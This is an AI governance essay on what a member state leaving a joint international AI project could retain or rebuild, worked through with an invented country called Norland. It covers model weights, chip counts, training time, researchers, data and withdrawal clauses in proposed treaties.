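A stored model would also undermine the uninvention thesis, which assumes that skills are lost when the people who have them retire or die. A state that had stopped all AI work for twenty years could resume it with the model's help, if it still had chips that could run the file. Before resuming, the state could use the model to train its engineers and warn them about mistakes that would otherwise set them back weeks. The model would not cover developments after its training, but engineers could give it newer papers.

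Supporters of chip controls can reply that automated researchers need chips for their experiments as much as human researchers do, and that running the agents also takes chips. This reply is good for work at the frontier but weak for small experiments. A thousand H100s running for a month provide 720,000 chip-hours, enough for 18,000 projects the size of those in TasteVal. A state with that many chips would run out of good ideas to test before it ran out of computing for small tests, but it would not have enough chips to use the results at full scale.

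Better judgement gets more out of the same chips. A multiplier of 2.3 means getting the same result in less than half the time on the same hardware. But the former partners have the same model or a newer one, so they get more out of their chips too. The departing state would reach a particular dangerous ability sooner than with human researchers alone, but it might not catch up with its former partners.

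Agents can save some computing by thinking longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do this, its runs cost 53 per cent more and it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient with its experiments, though the true effect could be zero. Accurately predicting an experiment's result would save more, since nobody would need to run the experiment. Models are getting better at these predictions, but on the current trend they would not get close to the limit set by random variation until about 2030.

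An AI version of the Nth Country Experiment could settle much of the question of whether a model can replace skilled people. The organisers would give a frontier model's weights and a few thousand chips to each of two teams, one of competent engineers who had never worked at a leading developer and one of veterans. Each team would have a year to train the best new model it could, choosing its own problems and with no ready-made score to guide it. A third team, of veterans with no AI help, would show how much the model contributed. If the novices kept up with the veterans who had the same model, a joint project should worry far more about the weights than about what its engineers remember. If the novices fell well behind, the skilled people would still be worth retaining.

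## What a state leaving a joint AI project could carry away and use

### An invented case

How much a departing state gains depends on how many researchers and chips it has, and whether it has a copy of the model's weights. Suppose, for example, that an invented country, Norland, belongs to a joint project with several richer allies. The project's best model fills one terabyte and took 10^27 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. Norland has 10,000 chips on its own soil, each about as good as Nvidia's H100, and 60 of its researchers work at the project's central site. After a quarrel, Norland leaves the project and calls them home.

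These sizes are realistic for a middling member. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing capacity of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, so Norland would have about an eighth of their combined capacity. The 10^27 figure comes from Belfield, who expected leading training runs to use between 10^27 and 10^28 operations by about 2028.

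Sixty researchers are enough for the core of a team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts 168 authors on the paper describing Kimi K2 and 199 on DeepSeek's V3 paper. But it also quotes David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI laboratory in 2025 and estimated that fewer than 150 people in the whole field could be trusted with a giant computing budget. Norland would be unlikely to have more than a few of them.

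### What the partners can demand, block or wait out

Norland's partners can't demand that its researchers, who are its own citizens, stay, but they can invite some of them to. A 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced technology. If 20 of the 60 researchers accepted such an offer, Norland would get 40 back and have gaps in expertise where the other 20 had worked. The partners can also block their own citizens from taking jobs in Norland. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

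When seconded staff go home, the partners cannot erase what those staff know and can only wait for it to become outdated. The draft agreement provides for interviews with people who have worked on restricted research, and a joint project could likewise interview its seconded staff before they leave. The interviews would show the partners which methods to assume the departing state has.

When a state leaves, its partners can collect the project's laptops, close accounts and require a signed statement that no copies of notes or code remain. They can almost never be certain they have recovered everything, because a million lines of code take up a few tens of megabytes, which fits on any phone. They would do better to keep the code from the start on central machines where researchers could use it but not download it. Norland's team would then have to rewrite it from memory, though AI coding agents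 have made that much quicker.

Norland may have its own demands about data. Abecassis and colleagues propose that members pool specialised datasets and share the cost of expert labels, which are among the most expensive data to obtain. If Norland had contributed hospital records, it could ask its partners to delete the files, but the project's model would already have learned from them. The partners could also demand that Norland delete shared files, and they could stop sending new ones. Some of the old files would stay valuable for a long time, since an expert's worked solution to a physics problem will be as useful for training in ten years as it is today.

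The partners can demand the chips only if the treaty gave them that right. Otherwise they can block spare parts and new deliveries, but the old chips would wear out slowly. At the fault rate Meta reported for its H100s, about 9 per cent a year, Norland would still have about 7,500 working chips after three years without repairing any.

If Norland has a readable copy of the weights, the partners can demand that Norland delete it, but they can't check whether it has. They can also block Norland's access to updates and more chips, and wait for newer models to supersede the copy.

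Knowledge of which ideas failed is the hardest item to list and even harder to recover. Suppose Norland's researchers remember 20 ideas that the project tested and dropped, and that each test used 1,000 chips for a month. Repeating the tests would take 20,000 chip-months, or two months on Norland's entire cluster. Norland would save that time even if its researchers took no documents, and the partners could not prevent this. They could only wait for the knowledge to go out of date, and some of it may never do so, because an idea that failed for a basic mathematical reason will keep failing.

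### How many copies the chips can run

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Norland needs at least 13 of them to hold a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model. It would need eight of the newer H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. The chips also need working memory for the text the model is reading and writing. Servers usually contain eight chips, so it is convenient to give each copy of the model two servers. Their 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which leaves 280 for working memory.

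10,000 chips ÷ 16 chips per copy = 625 copies

Each copy can work on several tasks at once. The number varies greatly with the model's design, but if a long task uses 10 gigabytes of working memory, one copy has room for 28 tasks and all the copies together have room for 17,500. That is plenty for Norland's ministries, its intelligence service and a few laboratories, but it would not be enough to offer the model to a population of several million.

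A single copy might also escape the strictest rule anyone has proposed. The draft agreement requires a withdrawing state to give up or disable every covered cluster, defined as a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Norland could keep one set of exactly 16 H100s and still hold the whole model in memory. Doing so might break its general duty to show that it can't deploy dangerous systems, but inspectors would have to find those two servers among all the others in the country.

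### How long training would take

An H100-class chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so the calculation assumes 40 per cent of that rate.

10,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 290 days, and one of 10^27, the size of the project's latest run, takes about eight years. Belfield puts the training of Llama 3 at 4 × 10^25 operations, so Norland could train a model on the scale of the best open ones of 2024 in just under four months, but repeating the project's latest run would not be practical. Either job would occupy all 10,000 chips and leave none for running a model in the meantime.

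Norland would need less than eight years, because better methods will reduce the work. Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year and that Norland learns of the improvements promptly. If it waits a year before starting, the run will take about 2.6 years, for a total of 3.6 years. If it waits two years, the run will take less than 11 months, for a total of about 2.9 years. Waiting three years raises the total to 3.3 years. Norland's best plan is therefore to experiment for two years and then train, so a copy of the weights would save it about three years.

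A copy would save Norland much less time if somebody published an equally good model. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones after about four months on average, and Norland could download one. Abecassis and colleagues expect this lag to grow, because security agencies will press developers not to publish models with dangerous abilities. If they are right, a copy would save Norland a few months for ordinary models and up to three years for those its partners would most like to keep from it.

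### How fast the gap grows

At recent rates, the partners' training compute grows fivefold a year and their methods become about three times as efficient, so their effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. The table shows how much this extends their lead over Norland if Norland never gets another chip.

| Time since leaving | Growth in the partners' training compute | Growth in the efficiency of their methods | Gap if Norland learns nothing new | Gap if Norland learns of new methods four months late |
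|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 7 times |
| 3 years | 125 times | 27 times | about 3,400 times | about 175 times |

These factors widen a gap that existed from the start. If the project trained its model in 100 days, it used about 290,000 chips of this kind, 29 times as many as Norland has. If Norland then learned nothing for a year, the partners could put about 430 times as much effective compute into a model as Norland could over the same training period.

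The figures are rough for several reasons. The fivefold growth would stop if the partners paused for safety or ran short of money. The two rates are also linked, because better methods help most on large training runs. Norland might smuggle or rent some chips. A model trained with 15 times the effective compute is better, but far less than 15 times as good at anything a user would notice. The factor of 15 measures how hard it would be for Norland to catch up with its own resources, though for most purposes a country using a year-old model is just a year behind.

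### Hosted access, joint custody and a full copy

What Norland can do depends most on how the project had held its weights.

| Arrangement | First day | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | No project model, but an open-weight one about four months behind | Has adapted open models, or finished one run of 10^26 operations | Could have trained its own equal of the model it lost |
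| Joint encrypted custody | An encrypted file it can't open, unless its own machines were running the model | As with hosted access if the protection held, or as with a full copy if it failed | The same |
| Full copy | 625 copies of the best model in the project | The same model with a year of its own improvements, against a newer one | An old model that still runs, on about 470 copies if it repaired no chips |

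If Norland has only hosted access, it loses the model within minutes but keeps its people, its chips and any answers it has saved. It would be sensible to download the best open-weight model and improve it with those answers and what the researchers learned, since this takes far fewer chips than starting again. After a year, Norland might have something close to the model it lost, provided developers elsewhere kept publishing. If they stopped, it would have to rely on the three-year plan.

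Joint custody is the least predictable of the arrangements. If Norland held only an encrypted file and its own part of the key, it would be no better off than with hosted access unless enough other members helped it open the file. But Norland's 10,000 chips are useful to the project, which might well have been running the model on them. The readable weights would then be in Norland's buildings on the day of the break, and its engineers would try to extract them before a restart let the partners withhold the key. Within weeks or months, Norland would effectively have either a full copy or nothing. The project could avoid this risk by using Norland's chips only for experiments and older models, but that would waste some of what Norland had contributed.

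With a full copy, Norland starts with a model as capable as its partners' but cannot use it as widely. It can begin from the finished weights and spend the year's computing on further training instead of repeating the first 10^27 operations. It can also use the model to do research alongside its 60 people, but the chips running the model are then unavailable for training. If Norland split its cluster evenly between the two uses, it would have 312 copies at work, and a training run of 10^26 operations would take 580 days.

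After three years, Norland would struggle to compete with its former partners using the same model, but it could have used the model throughout that time to work on a weapons design problem. If that was what the partners feared, the danger depended almost entirely on what Norland held on the first day.

### What existing proposals say about leaving

The draft agreement has the most detailed terms, although it aims to halt the development of superintelligence rather than to build AI jointly. A state may leave on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During its 12 months' notice, it must give up its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines, or make them permanently inoperable. The drafters had not readily found such requirements in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties.

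A state that has left is also still subject to the agreement's "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These actions range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres. The drafters left some stronger measures out of the agreement but list them as options. Members could install kill switches in one another's clusters, use chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, or put key data centres in third countries that could seize them.

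Norland's case shows why the drafters focus on chips. The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and Norland's cluster could exceed that in less than three days. But the withdrawal article doesn't mention model weights, code or researchers. Weights might count as "ASI-enabling assets", which the state must also surrender, though the only example given is chipmaking equipment. The agreement's checks on researchers apply to members, so a state that had completed its withdrawal could stop cooperating with those checks.

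One of the drafters has since acknowledged having little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, because the team has no special expertise in this area, and expects governments to negotiate them heavily. An obvious objection is that no great power would sign a treaty that required it to dismantle its data centres before leaving. The drafters answer that leaving would be unattractive anyway. They imagine world leaders who already fear superintelligence and deny chips to every country outside the agreement. The clause might hardly matter if governments were that frightened, but if they were less so, a state could ignore it, as North Korea ignored the sanctions that followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

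How much notice a state should give before leaving is also open to dispute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for a similar agreement, because a country outside it could build a large data centre in about that time and the members might need to respond. Most of the 86 treaties in a study Finke cites require longer notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

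A joint project would care about notice for a different reason, which is what a departing member could do in that time. In four months Norland's chips could do a training run the size of Llama 3's, and in 12 months a run of more than 10^26 operations. A long notice period would give the partners time to change keys and inspect sites, but if Norland kept its access, it would have the same time to copy files and question colleagues. The project could suspend a member's access on the day the member gives notice and keep the member's duties in force until the period ends. A careful government would then copy files before giving notice, so this rule would work best against a state that left in a hurry.

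Neither of the two plans for an actual joint project goes into this much detail. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies without the United States or China. It has no terms for withdrawal. Founders would decide whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or publish them. Under a licence, the remaining members would have a legal claim against a former member that kept using the models. If the models were run centrally, they could cut off a former member's access. If the models were published, they would have no way to recall them.

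Other parts of the blueprint would make recall harder. Members would regularly share research findings, and could contribute to joint training while keeping their computing centres under national control. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, and say an agreement must provide for secrets that members develop together. They don't say who would own those secrets after a member left. They argue that the project could recruit researchers because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and governments could "call home" many of them. A member that left could also call its researchers home.

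A departure would also hurt the partners more in this plan than in an American-led one. With 79,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, a training run of 10^27 operations would take about a year. Without Norland's 10,000, it would take 53 days longer. Norland could use the threat of that delay as leverage before it left, and might get better terms than a member whose chips the project hardly needed.

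Belfield addresses leaving in a single clause. Allies could raise concerns and "could always withdraw participation", and this possibility would encourage the United States to make decisions most of them could accept. Belfield doesn't say what a departing ally must return or may keep. The plan does limit what an ally would have, since the main clusters would be in the United States, under American security. But licensed organisations in each member state might hold the weights, and they could also buy the project's chips once the project had moved to a newer generation, so an ally might end up with a cluster much like Norland's.

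Threatening to leave gives an ally influence only if the others would lose something if it left. Unlike the Netherlands, Norland has no chipmaking machines to withhold. If Norland had access only to hosted models and then left, the United States would lose little beyond Norland's share of the funding. Making know-how easy to recall would therefore also give weaker members less say while they remained in the project.

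The American law on nuclear cooperation lists what a partner may have to give back. If governments turned either plan into a treaty without a similar provision, general treaty law would fill part of the gap. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a member can withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies such a right, or everyone consents. So Norland might have no right to leave. But another article preserves legal situations that a treaty created before a member left. If the project had lawfully given Norland a copy of the weights, Norland could argue that it could keep the copy.

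### What restrictions cost the project

A partner that can carry nothing away has less reason to join. One can put this as a simple sum:

value of joining = (1 − p) × value of remaining a member + p × value of what it keeps if it leaves − its contribution

Here p is the chance that the state will leave or that the others will push it out. Suppose remaining a member is worth 100 to Norland and its contribution costs 70. If Norland puts p at 20 per cent and would keep nothing after a break, joining is worth 10. If it puts p at 40 per cent and would still keep nothing, joining is worth −10, and it should stay out. If it could keep something worth 50, joining would be worth 10 even with p at 40 per cent.

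Strict terms therefore deter the states that think a break is most likely. This is partly an advantage, because the project would rather not admit a country that plans to leave. Generous terms have the opposite fault, since a state that can keep more has less to lose by leaving. But p also includes the chance that the host will cut off a loyal member, which Norland can't control. After the American order of June 2026, European governments have good reason to think such a cutoff more likely than they once did.

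The main difficulty with making know-how recallable is that a switch that can shut out a former member can also shut out a current one. Abecassis and colleagues would guarantee members access to the models, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey offer the same guarantee as an answer to Europe's dependence on American companies. A member that wants to be sure of that access will want its own copy of the models, or at least a share in controlling the switch. Joint custody, which Forethought proposes, is the obvious compromise, but each member would have to trust hardware that a determined host may be able to defeat.

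How much members will tolerate depends on their alternatives. Chatham House advises countries that align themselves with an AI superpower to put the terms in writing and keep open the option to leave. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that an allied frontier project would cost about $500 billion and treats it as the only true hedge against the United States restricting access. A country that can't afford a share of that may accept hosted access on almost any terms, or it may decide that a free model a few months behind the frontier is good enough and that a partnership that could cut it off isn't worth the contribution.

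Some benefits attract members without giving them much to carry away. The MIRI team would offer time on the coalition's computing clusters, which members would lose when they left. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* suggests tiers of membership, so that a project could grow while protecting sensitive technology. The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's model for the allied project, also has tiers, which reflect what each country pays and how much technology it receives. Under such a system, Norland might get hosted access and a share of the profits, while two or three closer allies held the weights. The project could also keep part of each member's contribution as a deposit and refund it to a departing state that let inspectors remove its chips. The deposit would help recover hardware, but inspectors still could not certify that Norland had deleted a file.

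The project could also give each member a full copy of every model after a delay. If it waited until open-weight models had caught up, Norland would receive a copy that its partners couldn't take back in a later dispute, without the restrictions on military use that Meta attached to its models. The partners would give away little that the public didn't already have. The arrangement would fail for a model so dangerous that nobody published an equal. The partners would then have to either make Norland wait indefinitely for the model it probably most wanted or hand over a copy they could never get back.
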